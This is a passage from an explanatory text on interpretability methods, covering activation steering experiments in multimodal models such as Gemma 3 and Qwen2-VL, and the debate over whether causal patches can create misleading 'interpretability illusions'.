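In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied objects, styles, emotions and abstract concepts in six models, including two sizes of Gemma 3. For objects, they used 100 pairs of images with and without a given object, such as a cat. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation without the object from the average with it, then added the difference to the model's activations while it described another image. For example, when they added the difference for fish while a model described a picture of fruit, it described a glass that seemed to contain a fish.

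At the best layer, a judge model found the added object in 59.6% of descriptions from the smaller Gemma 3 and 63.9% from the larger one. The effect was concentrated in a few layers. On a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (equal across all layers), its spread was 0.012 for the smaller model and 0.099 for the larger, compared with 0.307 and 0.410 for abstract concepts.

In Gemma 3, the best layer for an object tended to be near 19 or 33. Deng and colleagues compared the objects that peaked at each layer and found no clear difference in the meanings of their names or in their concept directions, so there is no sign that the model handles animals at one depth and tools at another.

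The directions came from images, so this experiment doesn't test for a code shared with text. It may also have the output problem, because the researchers took the activations from the last token, when the model was about to describe the object. Repeating the experiment with directions from text, and asking about the object's category instead of requesting a description, would address both problems.

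### When a successful patch misleads

Patching can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. In Case B, adding the difference between two words gave (3, −1, 2), an image with activity on the word unit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many intervention methods produce such states. Some are harmless, but others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use and so seem to confirm a false explanation.

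Makelov and colleagues describe a special case in which a swap along a single direction changes the network's answer, even though the units involved don't normally carry category information to it. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for dogs and −1 for hammers, but no later layer uses it. Unit 2 is 0 for both, but a positive value would make the network answer "animal". A dog is then at (1, 0) and a hammer at (−1, 0). Swapping the dog's value into the hammer along the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves the hammer to (0, 1), so the answer changes to "animal".

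Random directions may not reveal this problem, because training can find a diagonal direction that works. Swapping both units reveals it here, because the hammer becomes (1, 0) and the answer stays the same. The average dog and the average hammer differ only on unit 1, so steering with that difference would correctly have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found examples in real language models and expect the problem to be common inside individual layers. They consider it less likely in the residual stream, the running total passed between layers, where Juan and colleagues made their swaps. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Whichever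 side is right, there is good reason to test a learned direction on new concepts and to compare its effect with that of swapping the whole activation.

A patch can also break the network. When *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moved activations from early layers of Qwen2-VL's language model into its last three, the score for the correct answer fell by up to 14.77 and the output collapsed. A similar move within the vision encoder changed the score by less than 1. A failed patch between distant layers is therefore weak evidence about whether modalities share a code.

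Even when a swap succeeds and the test is valid, the result applies only to the layer, position and strength tested. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, adding the direction at five times its usual strength still worked well in middle layers but failed badly in the last ones. The researcher should therefore use one set of concepts to choose the layer and another to test it, and report the results for every layer.
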